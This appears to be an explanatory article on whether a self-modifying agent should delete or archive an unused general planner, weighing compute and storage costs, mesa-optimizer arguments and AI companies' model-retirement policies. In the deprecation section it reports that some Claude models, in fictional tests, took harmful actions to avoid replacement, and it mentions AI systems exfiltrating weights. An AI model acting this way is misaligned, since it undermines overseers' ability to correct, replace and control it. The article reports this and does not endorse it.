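# Storing or deleting an agent's unused general planner

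## What it means to archive or delete a general planner

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that serve some goal. The textbook rational agent has a utility function, which scores possible futures by how much the agent prefers them, and a set of probabilities for what each action would lead to. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those scores weighted by probability. Some agents can also modify themselves by rewriting their code, retraining their neural networks, or changing which of their components run.

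An agent may stop using its slow, general planner once faster, narrower routines do most of the planner's work. It can then delete the planner or store it in case the agent needs it again.

### Planners and heuristics

A general planner is a procedure that can take many different goals and, using a model of the world, search for actions that reach each one. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2022), calls its central property retargetability, meaning that the same procedure works when given a new goal. His example is A*, a path-finding algorithm that takes any start and end point on a map. The same code can find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle or to Sacramento, so the planner can break a long trip into legs and plan each leg as a separate goal.

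Wentworth's test for a planner is whether its plan solves the problem it was given. The planner doesn't have to list whole plans and score them one by one. A person planning a trip to the grocery store, for example, usually starts from the tightest constraint, such as a free hour in the calendar, and fills in the rest later. A large neural network can therefore count as a planner whatever its internals look like. The definition is imprecise in borderline cases. A routine that fits straight lines to data also accepts endless different inputs, but it can't plan a response to a port strike, so the range of goals has to be broad.

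Heuristics are fast rules or trained policies that map situations to actions without such a search. Wentworth uses the word slightly differently, for hints that steer a search, such as straight-line distance to the destination. Those hints depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal, whereas a trained policy usually has its goal built in.

A hypothetical logistics agent runs deliveries for a company. Its planner is a neural network with one trillion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, which take up one terabyte at one byte each. In its first weeks, the agent uses the planner for every decision, including which van takes which parcel, how to get round a closed bridge and whether to open a second depot. After a year, a small routing policy handles almost every delivery. It reads addresses, loads and traffic and outputs the next stop. The policy works well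 for new addresses, but it has no input for a request to minimise fuel instead of lateness.

### How planning turns into heuristics

The agent builds the routing policy from the planner's own work. It runs the planner on the jobs that arrive and logs each situation with the action the planner chose. It then turns the log into a fast routine, either by caching, which means storing finished answers and looking them up when a similar situation comes back, or by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the planner's choices so that it also covers situations near the logged ones. Finally, the agent adds a check that sends familiar jobs to the routine and the rest to the planner. The planner's new answers join the log, so the planner has less to do each round.

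Caching a plan takes some care because the details differ every time. In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) removed names and numbers from each plan that a language-model agent had completed and stored the remaining template under a keyword. When a new request matched a keyword, a small model filled in the template. When nothing matched, the large planner model wrote a new plan. Costs fell by 50.31% on average, and the agent kept 96.61% of the accuracy it had when the large model did all the planning. The models in the main experiments are old (GPT-4o as the planner and an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the small model), so the exact saving would differ today.

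Distillation has a longer record in games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes Expert Iteration, in which a tree search (the expert) looks ahead through possible moves and a neural network (the apprentice) learns to imitate what the search finds. The apprentice then guides the next round of search. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, uses the same scheme. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that a search finds strong actions from one position but learns nothing that carries over to others, while a network generalises across positions. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that the search in Expert Iteration remains available for queries after training, so discarding it would be a separate decision.

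Symbolic AI had its own version decades earlier. When Soar, a cognitive architecture from the 1980s, cannot choose its next step, it reaches an impasse, sets a subgoal and reasons its way out. A learning process called chunking then writes a new rule from that reasoning. The next time, according to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), the rule bypasses both the impasse and the reasoning. *Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving* describes chunking as "permanent goal-based caching". "Goal-based" matters for an agent that might discard its planner, because a rule learned under one goal may not help under another.

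Some recent systems run day to day without the general model. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that reads an environment's source code and writes a control policy as an ordinary program, which then runs without calling the language model again.

*Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) is the closest match to the logistics case, and it names a warehouse deciding what to pick and restock as one setting for its method. Vatsa and Eiers sorted an agent's logged conversations into a limited set of states, estimated each move's cost and results, and used a standard solver once to compute the best move in every state. A controller plays those moves and sends any state it has not seen back to the language model. On a simulated telecom help desk, this eliminated about 98% of the calls to Claude Opus 5.5, and the combination solved two more tasks than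 Opus did alone. On an inventory-ordering benchmark, the solved policy, running without a language model, beat every published method. The method helped little with fixing bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, where the hard part is writing code and few decisions repeat.

The telecom results are also a reason to be careful about discarding the model. Without the model, the controller solved 79% of tasks, compared with 96% for Opus alone. The few remaining calls to the model apparently accounted for a sizeable share of the successes, so how often a planner runs is a poor guide to how many more tasks would fail without it. Language models simulated the customers in these tests, and Vatsa and Eiers concede that real customers may vary more. If so, a real help desk would probably need the model more often.

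### Why an idle planner looks like waste

An agent that improves itself has a general reason to cut components that earn little. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked the argument out in the 2000s for systems that model their own programs and can change any part of them. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, starts from two programs that share a fixed amount of space *S*. The first gets *s* and the second gets *S* − *s*. More space generally makes a program faster, because it can keep answers instead of recomputing them (at the extreme, the whole program becomes a lookup table), but each extra unit of space helps less than the one before. Write *T*₁ and *T*₂ for the two average running times. The agent wants the smallest total, *T*₁(*s*) + *T*₂(*S* − *s*), and setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives:

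*T*₁′(*s*) = *T*₂′(*S* − *s*)

At the best split, one more unit of space would speed up either program by the same amount. If it would speed up the first program more, the agent should move space from the second program to the first until the gains are equal.

The argument also applies to resources other than space and goals other than speed. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) calls the general form the resource balance principle. It says that an agent should divide resources among its subsystems so that giving slightly more to any one of them would add the same expected utility. He applies it to computation, to the hardware behind sense organs and to the storage that memories take up. Making an efficiency gain uses resources once but benefits the agent for as long as it runs, so he expects such agents to look for these gains early.

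Some simple arithmetic, which is not in Omohundro, shows how this applies to the logistics agent. Let *p* be the share of deliveries on which the planner would do better than the routing policy, and *G* the average amount it would save on each of those. Keeping the planner available is worth *p* × *G* per delivery. In the first week, before there is a policy worth using, *p* is close to one. Suppose that after a year *p* has fallen to one in 100,000 and *G* is $50. The planner now saves an average of a twentieth of a cent per delivery, but the hardware that keeps it available costs as much as it did at the start. Under the principle, the agent should reassign that hardware if it would earn more doing anything else.

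The principle assumes an agent can shift resources a little at a time, but half of a neural network's weights do not make half a planner. The agent therefore has to compare the whole planner with the best alternative use of all the resources the planner uses. If the alternative is better, the planner loses all of those resources.

It is unclear how well any of this describes real systems. Omohundro derives an ideal allocation, and in 2007 he said that no self-improving system of the kind he meant existed yet. Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *Auto*, have since built a simpler, related system, a loop that records a language-model agent's decisions, compiles the repetitive ones into small programs and recompiles as new cases come in. On a stream of 300 support tickets, the cost per ticket fell from 59 millionths of a dollar to about 2 millionths. The tickets were artificial and only 56 of the texts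 were distinct, which favors a method that benefits from repetition. The loop also kept the original agent available throughout, but people designed it that way, and no agent was deciding whether to get rid of its own planner.

### Deleting the planner or storing it

Omohundro's principle applies to each resource separately, and an idle planner may waste processor time and fast memory without wasting disk space. Omohundro remarks in the Stanford talk that "space is pretty cheap". In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) attributes a system's choice of memories to the same drive for efficiency, and in his 2013 essay he expects agents to protect their data by keeping redundant copies in different places. An agent that followed all of this advice could well take the planner off the processor and leave it on the disk.

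Deletion means removing every copy of the planner that the agent controls. Dormant storage means keeping the planner in recoverable form without running it, and retrieval means restoring it to working use, including any repairs or updates it needs. For the logistics agent, both options free the expensive hardware, but only deletion also frees a terabyte of disk. If the hardware accounts for nearly all of the expense, storage saves nearly as much as deletion.

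Deletion may also be impossible to undo. The company might be able to buy another copy of the planner or train a replacement, at whatever that costs by then. The agent cannot rebuild the planner from its routing policy, because the policy reflects the planner's choices on ordinary deliveries and contains very little about how it would have handled anything else. An agent without a planner would also have to work out how to get one back using only its heuristics. The figure of one in 100,000 came from a single year, which may not have included a port strike. Being able to use the planner later therefore has some value even if the agent never does, which economists call option value.

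All of this assumes that the agent can bring a stored planner back, which an intact file does not guarantee. The agent first has to notice that it needs the planner, using the heuristics and checks that are still running. When Jaber and Jaber tested their system with a loose check on what counted as familiar, it answered 272 of the 300 tickets from its compiled program, and 48.9% of those answers were wrong without setting off any alarm. A routing policy that classifies a flooded district as heavy traffic would fail in the same way.

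A restored planner also has to work with the systems around it. Over several years the company may replace its maps, its dispatch software and the format of its orders, and a planner built for the old ones can produce plans that the new systems cannot execute. A small mismatch of this kind occurred in the same experiments when a generic model stood in for the original agent. It returned labels that the rest of the system did not accept, and the verification step rejected three updates in a row.

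The logistics planner's parameters hold both its skill at planning and its knowledge of roads, prices and depots, which dates from the year its training ended. Unless the agent can correct the outdated parts or give the planner current facts, its plan may be worse than the routing policy's guess.

Finally, the agent must still choose to use the planner. An agent that can modify itself may have changed its goals since it archived the planner, or may have come to treat every call to the planner as something to avoid. It could then recognise a problem that its heuristics cannot solve and still not use the working planner on its disk.

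## The costs of running, readying and storing a planner

How much the logistics agent would gain by deleting its planner instead of storing it depends on how much of the planner's cost comes from running it, keeping it ready and storing it. Running cost is the computation the planner uses each time it works on a problem. Readiness cost is the processors and fast memory the agent reserves so that the planner can start quickly, whether or not a problem arrives. Storage cost is the disk space the planner's code or weights take up.

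A planner in dormant storage is neither running nor kept ready, so deleting it instead saves the agent only the storage and any upkeep.

### Short programs and fast programs

A slow planner can be very small. A chess program that follows every line of play to the end of the game would play perfectly and fit in a few pages of code, but it would never finish choosing its first move. Practical programs stop looking ahead after a while and estimate who is winning. Stockfish, one of the strongest, can search from any legal position and takes up roughly 100 megabytes, most of it a neural network that makes those estimates.

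An endgame tablebase takes more storage but less computation. It lists the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, so a program can look up the answer without searching. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Syzygy Bases*, the Syzygy tables take up 939 MiB for three to five pieces (kings included), 149.2 GiB for six and 16.7 TiB (about 18 terabytes) for seven. The seven-piece tables are well over 100,000 times the size of Stockfish. The tables are useless on their own early in a game, which starts with 32 pieces.

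Better compression is unlikely to close that gap. The seven-piece set covers about 424 trillion positions and already uses only roughly a third of a bit for each. Some endings compress much better than others. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that the tables for six pieces against a lone king make up only 1% of the set, because such endings are trivial. Syzygy also saves a lot of disk space by leaving out some of the data for one of the two sides, so a program that needs a missing value has to search one move ahead.

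A fairly short program generates the tables. It works backwards from checkmate and other known wins, as Lichess explains, and marks each earlier position according to what it can lead to. Generating all the six-piece tables took about five days on a six-core computer with 64 GB of memory, according to Chess Programming Wiki. A chess player who runs out of disk space should delete the tables and keep the search program, because five days of computing would restore the six-piece tables, while the tables contain no method for choosing a move when twenty pieces are on the board.

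The sizes are reversed in the logistics agent, which has a one-terabyte planner and a small routing policy. A path-finding algorithm such as A* fits on a page, but it also needs a map, and the logistics planner's weights have to hold the equivalent of that map. A planner can therefore be enormous even when its search procedure is short.

### Whether training favours search

The same trade-off between length and speed affects whether a trained network would contain a planner. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues considered what kind of program a training process is likely to find in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Gradient descent, the usual process, adjusts a network's parameters in small steps until the network does well on its task. The resulting network may be a bundle of heuristics, or it may run its own search, in which case they call it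 a mesa-optimizer.

The compression argument starts from the claim that training processes tend to favor simple solutions. Suppose the task is to solve one long, complicated maze. A fairly short program that can find a path through any maze would be shorter than one that lists every turn. A training process that favors short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver, even though it trained on only one maze.

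Hubinger and colleagues also give a toy model of when search pays. Suppose an environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The training process has *P* bits of optimization power, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It spends *f*(*x*) bits on building a network that can do *x* bits of searching whenever a situation comes up. It spends the rest on heuristics, which it has to spread over all *N* situations. The total applied to each situation is:

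(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives *f*′(*x*) = *N*. If each addition to search capacity is harder to build than the last, a larger *N* makes it worth building more. An agent should rely mostly on heuristics if it meets few kinds of situation, and build more search capacity if it keeps meeting new kinds. This fits the logistics agent fairly well, since a port strike is unlike its ordinary deliveries, which are much the same.

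The formula has no term for the time spent running the search. Hubinger and colleagues treat running time separately, and expect that penalizing a program's length would favor search, while penalizing its running time would discourage it. Under a time penalty, the training process would do more of the computation in advance and leave the network with ready-made heuristics.

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) objects that modern training resembles the second case much more than the first. The standard measure of a program's complexity is the length of its shortest description, which doesn't include how long the program takes to run. Human programmers care about length because longer programs take more of their time. Gradient descent searches for the parameters that perform best in a network with a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory. Any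 computation used to compare options can't be used for a better policy. Vendrov thinks that gradient descent favors short descriptions too weakly, if at all, to make up for that.

He allows for exceptions. An agent trained on randomised mazes may have no shortcuts to learn, so searching puts it at little disadvantage compared with the alternatives. Future training methods might also build networks from compressed descriptions, as evolution builds brains from a much smaller genome.

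Wentworth argues in reply that a search can generate its own heuristics by dropping some of a problem's constraints. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for example, leaves the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps in choosing the next corridor to try. He also argues that a network needs fewer separate parts if it can reuse one procedure on every piece of a large problem, as A* does with the legs of a trip.

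Some of this disagreement is about the word "search". Vendrov uses it to mean a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best one, and he says a person who considers a few dozen options is hardly searching. Wentworth's definition does not depend on how many candidates the planner considers, so a planner in his sense could use so little computation that much of Vendrov's objection would not apply.

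In the comments on his post, Vendrov says that gradient descent finds functions with a small norm (a mathematical measure of size), which need not have short descriptions. Neither he nor Wentworth tested this on trained networks, so we can't assume that a network contains a compact planner that could be copied out. The logistics agent avoids this problem because its planner is a separate network with its own file.

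Hubinger and colleagues and Vendrov agree that search can make a program shorter but require more computation. Whether to run a planner depends mostly on how much computation it needs, and whether to keep it on disk depends mostly on its length. An agent can therefore have good reason to stop running a planner but almost no reason to delete it.

### A monthly bill for the logistics planner

Cloud companies charge by the gigabyte for object storage, which keeps files on remote disks. Amazon's list price for its standard service has for years been about 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month in its main US regions. At that price, storing the logistics planner's one terabyte costs about $23 a month.

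Keeping a model of about that size ready to run costs far more. When Anthropic announced in 2025 that it would withdraw general programming access to Claude 3 Opus, an independent researcher who used the model heavily estimated the cost of serving it. The researcher guessed that the model had about one trillion parameters and assumed that holding them would take 32 of Nvidia's H200 processors. That hardware costs about $1 million, or about $50,000 a month in financing and wear over its life. Assuming that Anthropic gets large discounts, the researcher halved the monthly figure to $25,000, or $35 an hour. Renting the same hardware at retail would cost about $120 an hour.

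On these figures, readiness costs about 1,100 times as much as storage. The estimate is rough and assumes that the model runs at full numerical precision, which the researcher describes as a low-confidence assumption. Full precision usually means two bytes per parameter, and the logistics planner uses one, so it might need only half the hardware. Readiness would then cost $12,500 a month, still more than 500 times the price of storage. At retail prices, 32 processors would cost nearly $88,000 a month. Readiness would still cost more than storage if the storage price were wrong by a factor of ten.

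Running the planner costs little by comparison if the agent rarely needs it. For example, six hours of use a month would cost $210 at the discounted rate and $720 at retail. If the agent keeps the hardware all month, nearly all of the $25,000 pays for hours when the planner is idle.

After a year, the planner was saving an average of a twentieth of a cent per delivery, so the company would need 50 million deliveries a month to cover $25,000. A stored planner has a much smaller fixed cost, but the agent has to pay for hardware each time it retrieves the planner. An hour of hardware at the retail rate costs more than the $50 the planner would save on a typical difficult delivery. The agent would therefore do better to handle such deliveries without the planner, or to collect several for one session. It would retrieve the planner immediately only for something like a port strike that affects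 thousands of parcels.

The $23 pays for one copy of the weights. A second copy elsewhere would double the cost, and test runs or an archive of the planner's training data would add more.

### Uneven demand and slow starts

Keeping a model ready would cost nothing if hardware could start instantly and somebody else could use it the rest of the time. The researcher's estimate begins with this ideal case, in which Anthropic would profit from the model even if its processors were busy only 7% of the time. In practice, processors take time to load a model. The researcher guessed tens of seconds to minutes for Claude 3 Opus, again with low confidence, because the guess assumes that Anthropic was still serving it with fairly old software. A provider that cannot make its users wait has to keep the model loaded on some hardware.

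The number of processors needed depends on peak demand. The researcher estimated that a group of 32 processors could handle about 20 medium-length conversations at once, then simulated demand using 18 months of personal usage records. If users acted independently and at random times, the group could serve about 250 people and stay within its limit with 95% confidence. Adding the usual daily pattern of work cut the number of people to 75. People also tend to use a model in bursts, with one session leading to another, and including this reduced the number to 50. Adding a slight tendency for everyone's interest to rise at the same time reduced it to 25, and the simulation still showed outages of about an hour a couple of times a week.

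These numbers come from one person's habits multiplied many times, so they are a poor forecast for any other group, though the direction of the effect is more reliable. Average demand barely changed as the researcher added each pattern, but the hardware needed per user rose tenfold because the requests arrived at the same time.

A company with 100 depots would have the same problem. On most days no depot needs the planner, but a snowstorm could make thirty of them need it in the same hour, when late answers do the most damage. The agent can pay all year for enough hardware to handle a storm, or pay only for what an average day requires and leave the planner unavailable during the storm.

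The hardware also has other uses, as in Omohundro's resource balance. The researcher compared a group of processors busy 25% of the time, as with occasional research use, with one busy 70% of the time serving a newer model. The lost profit was $120,000 to $170,000 per group, apparently per month, or several times the cost of the hardware. These figures depend on guesses about Anthropic's prices and traffic, but they show why a provider short of processors might withdraw a model that still earns more than it costs to run.

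Waiting is the cheapest remedy. The researcher proposed a separate service for old models, with queues, scheduled hours and newer processors, and estimated that these changes together would cut costs by 60% to 80%. The logistics agent could likewise delay problems that aren't urgent. A decision about opening a second depot can wait until tomorrow, so the agent can load the planner from disk when processors are cheap. But a closed bridge needs an answer in minutes, and if the routing policy cannot handle it, only a planner that starts quickly will help.

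### Putting a model to sleep

An agent can keep a planner in a state between running on expensive processors and existing only as a file. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, has a sleep mode with two such levels. Sleep mode frees most of the memory on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, so that another model can use them.

At level 1, the program copies the model's weights from the GPU to the computer's main memory, which is slower and cheaper. At level 2, it discards the weights and reads them back from disk when the model wakes. The program keeps running in both cases, which saves considerable time. vLLM's developers measured how long two small models, Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) and Phi-3-vision (about 4 billion), took to wake on an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU.

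| State of the model | Where the weights are | Wake time, Qwen3-0.6B | Wake time, Phi-3-vision | Main memory used while idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 sleep | Main memory | 0.26 seconds | 0.82 seconds | Gigabytes |
| Level 2 sleep | Disk | 0.85 seconds | 2.58 seconds | Megabytes |
| Switched off | Disk | 37.6 seconds | 58.1 seconds | Minimal |

A model in level 2 sleep wakes more than twenty times faster than a switched-off model restarts, although both have to read their weights from disk. Reading the file is therefore a small part of a full restart. Most of the time goes on starting the program, setting up memory, compiling the routines that run on the GPU and recording the order in which to run them. A sleeping model keeps the results of this work. A copy of the weights in object storage does not include them, so an agent that retrieves the copy has to repeat the work, and needs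 software that still functions to do it.

The feature's developers ran these tests, on models much smaller than the logistics planner. For large models, they report wake times of about 3 to 6 seconds at level 1. Phi-3-vision's level 2 result implies a reading speed of about 3 gigabytes per second. At that speed, reading a terabyte would take over five minutes, though it would take less time with several disks working in parallel and more over a slow network connection. Even so, a wait of minutes is short for a planner that the agent uses twice a year.

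A one-terabyte planner sleeping at level 1 takes up a terabyte of main memory, which costs far more than a terabyte of disk. Level 2 needs much less, though the amount grows with the model. In an example on vLLM's *Sleep Mode* manual page, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is spread over four GPUs, and level 2 frees 80 GiB on each GPU while keeping 2.35 GiB per GPU in main memory. The model also needs enough free GPU memory to wake up, so it cannot wake if another job has taken that memory and cannot stop.

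Both levels also discard the model's cached intermediate results for the text it was processing. If a planner is put into sleep mode halfway through a plan, it has to process the problem again when it resumes, unless the agent saved those results elsewhere. vLLM's developers advise against using sleep mode when switches between models happen only once a day or once a week. By that standard, the logistics agent should shut its planner down completely once emergencies become rare, and accept the longer startup time.

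### Where storage is expensive

A terabyte is cheap in a data centre, but a delivery drone or a van's onboard computer may have 64 gigabytes for everything. The planner would not fit. A smaller version might, but it would take space from maps, camera footage or the routing policy, and the agent would lose whatever use it had for them. vLLM's manual describes a mild version of this problem in data centres. It recommends level 2 when another program, such as one training a model, has filled the main memory and left no room for the weights.

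A small device can keep the planner elsewhere and fetch it over a network. This brings the cost back down to a few dollars a month, but retrieval then depends on a connection that a flood could cut just when the device needs the planner. Chess is easier on small devices because the general method takes up less space than the stored answers. A phone has room for Stockfish but nowhere near enough for the seven-piece tables.

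Unlike an agent that can save its planner to disk, an animal that stops using part of its brain still has to feed the cells. The Mexican tetra makes it possible to estimate how much energy this takes, because the species has a form with eyes that lives in rivers and an eyeless form that lives in dark caves. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated the energy used by the eyes and the optic tectum, a part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. Vision took 15% of the energy a one-gram fish uses at rest, but 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, because the eyes and brain get smaller relative to the body as the fish grows.

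A fish in a dark cave would gain nothing from the energy that vision uses. Biologists disagree about whether cavefish lost their eyes to save that energy, and the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that vision uses energy. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* points out that few studies have tested whether food is scarce in these caves. One very experienced observer of the fish doubted that it is, though conditions may have been different when the fish first moved in.

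An earlier experiment on the same species found something closer to the energy used to stay ready. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, kept both forms swimming at a fixed speed and measured their oxygen use. In constant darkness, river fish still used more oxygen during the hours that would have been daytime, in effect preparing for daylight. Cavefish had no such rhythm, and they used 27% less energy than river fish when each form had its natural light conditions.

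The human brain seems to use most of its energy whether or not a person is thinking hard. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reviews measurements of the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel. The brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest. Effortful, goal-directed thought raises the brain's consumption by only about 5%, or about 1% of the body's resting total.

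That 5% covers many kinds of mental work, not just planning. The resting brain also uses energy for things such as storing memories and keeping its cells alive, but some of its energy use may keep it ready for new tasks. Jamadar and colleagues describe theoretical work suggesting that a much less active brain would use less energy at rest but would be slow and inefficient at starting a task.

An agent built like this would save very little energy if it stopped using its planner, because most of the planner's energy use continues while it is idle. To save much energy, the agent would have to get rid of the tissue, and then it would have no stored planner to retrieve. The same would be true of a machine whose planner existed only as a pattern in hardware that needed constant power and could not be copied to a disk. The logistics agent can copy its weights and turn the processors off, so keeping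 its planner takes little energy.

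## Three ways to keep an unused planner

The logistics agent can store its planner by copying a file. In another agent, the planner and the fast routines might be parts of one network, so there would be no separate planner file to copy. An agent could also discard the planner and keep only the code, data and settings needed to train it again. Depending on the method, the agent could get back the identical planner or one that is only roughly similar.

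### A frozen copy

A frozen copy is the planner's weights or code exactly as they were when the agent stopped using it. Running the copy on suitable hardware and software restores the same planner. The copy doesn't include any plan the planner was halfway through, or anything learned since then.

AI companies make a similar choice whenever they withdraw a model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released Claude model, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic calls this a small, low-cost step that leaves it able to offer past models again. It still retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number. As with the logistics agent's planner, keeping a model ready to use takes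 more resources than storing it.

Anthropic has reasons to keep retired models besides a possible future need for them. Some users prefer an old model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make this less likely. More speculatively, it thinks retirement might affect the models' welfare.

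Customers cannot use a retired model even if its weights are safe. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that requests to retired models fail and that customers get at least 60 days' notice before a retirement. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, is an exception. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users of its chat service can still talk to the model and that programmers can apply for access, so Opus 3 is retired but not dormant. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

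The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomes the policy but points out that it ends if the company shuts down. He suggests that Anthropic also arrange for someone else to take over the weights in that case. He thinks offering old models again could be surprisingly expensive, because engineers have to keep each one compatible with the company's current systems and running it on request also costs money.

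The mathematician Olle Haggstrom argues in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic should not have promised to keep its models' weights. He imagines Anthropic discovering, months after releasing a model, that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because thieves could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out, and Anthropic would have to break its promise. A reader replied that the company could store such a model offline for safety research and set a date for deleting it. This would keep the model available for a while but limit how long the danger lasts.

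In November 2025, Mowshowitz knew of no other company that had made a comparable promise. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested, so it evidently still had a working copy. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, though programmers kept access for the time being. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a user of OpenAI's forum asked the company to publish a policy on what happens to a model's weights after it is withdrawn. In *Proposal*, a Dutch developer asked Google to release the weights of Gemini 2.5 when it retired the model. These requests suggest that neither company had a policy its users could find.

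Elon Musk's company xAI has published an old model instead. In August 2025 it released its best model from 2024, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. The Grok 2.5 download is about 500 GB in 42 files, and Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* reports that running it takes eight GPUs and the program SGLang. Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, and he repeated the promise in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026).

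Publishing the planner solves Mowshowitz's problem, since the copies can outlast the company, but it makes Haggstrom's worse. A developer cannot recall weights once it has released them, as Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, most leading laboratories keep even their older models private, partly because competitors could train cheaper models to imitate them. An agent that published its planner could stop paying to store it and probably download it again later, but it could no longer delete every copy.

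### Archives in self-modifying agents

Anthropic's policy is too new to show how often an old model turns out to be useful. Coding agents that rewrite themselves provide better evidence, because researchers have run them with and without an archive of earlier versions.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple agent that can edit its own Python code. The underlying language model stays fixed, so only the agent's tools, instructions and workflow can change. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. A separate model reads the log of a task that the agent failed and proposes an improvement, which the agent writes into its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

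An agent's chance of being picked is proportional to:

1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the agent's score and *n* is the number of working successors the system has already made from it. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has no successors gets a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.047 for one that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine successors, its weight falls to 0.05, close to the weaker agent's. The weight never reaches zero, so the system can return to any archived version except one with a perfect score.

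After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, which always edited the latest working agent. This version reached 23.0% on SWE-bench and stayed at 14.0% on Polyglot.

That comparison exaggerates what the archive contributed. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalysed the logs and found that in the run without an archive, every working new version replaced its parent, however badly it scored. That run therefore lacked both old copies and any selection for better agents. The paper also simulated both SWE-bench runs using edits that made no difference on average. The median best score was 51% with the archive and 24% without it, very close to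 the real results. Much of the archive's value may come from letting the system go back after a bad edit.

Going back requires only one saved copy if the system always edits the best agent so far. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that does this, and it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot, about two-thirds of the full system's gain on each. The rest of the gain presumably came from agents that were not the best at the time. Twice on the SWE-bench run, an agent scored below its parent but had descendants that later beat every earlier version. Deleting agents that looked inferior would have prevented this. These figures seem to come from single runs, since one run of the full system on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

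In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran each version five times on tasks outside programming. Their agents can also rewrite the part of the program that decides how to improve the rest. With an archive, the median score was 0.710 at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and 0.372 at designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Without one, the medians were 0.0 and 0.116. The zero is less dramatic than it looks, because the starting agent also scored zero at predicting acceptances, having answered in the wrong format, and the 95% interval for the version without an archive reached 0.560. This comparison also has the flaw He found, because each new agent automatically replaced the last one.

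None of these agents had set aside a general planner, and people designed the archives. Still, the results show that an old version can be more useful than its current score suggests, especially when an agent keeps changing itself and many of the changes are bad.

An agent should also keep records with the copy. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes archives that store each runnable agent with its test results, work logs and a record of which version it came from. *SelfSearch* (2026) tested a related kind of record, which covers earlier attempts at self-improvement. When agents could not read these records, their average success on SWE-bench fell by 2.1 percentage points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. For the logistics planner, the useful records would list the problems it solved well, those it failed and the software it needed.

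A frozen copy can also be incomplete even if it looks complete. The archived SWE-bench agents are programs that call Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired from its own platforms on 28 October 2025. Under Anthropic's policy, the weights should still exist, but the archive's owners don't have them. Anyone restoring one of these agents may need to connect it to another model. Zhang and colleagues had already tried this with their best agent, which solved 59.5% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini. The starting agent solved 19.0% and 23.0% with the same two models. The saved code was clearly still useful, but how useful depended on a model that the archive did not contain. Anthropic has since retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet too.

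### A planner switched off inside a working network

Some language models can either answer at once or write out a long chain of reasoning first. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked one of them, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in each mode. The two requests named the same model and differed only in a setting that turned reasoning on or off. (He had to discard his first attempt at the fast mode, because the service he was using turned reasoning on by default.)

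The reasoning mode is a fair stand-in for a general planner, since the model can use the extra text to compare options and check a plan. Switching it off saves the computation that the extra text would take, but doesn't free any memory, because the fast mode uses the same weights. For the same reason, switching it back on takes no loading time. The reasoning mode stays as it was as long as nobody changes the weights.

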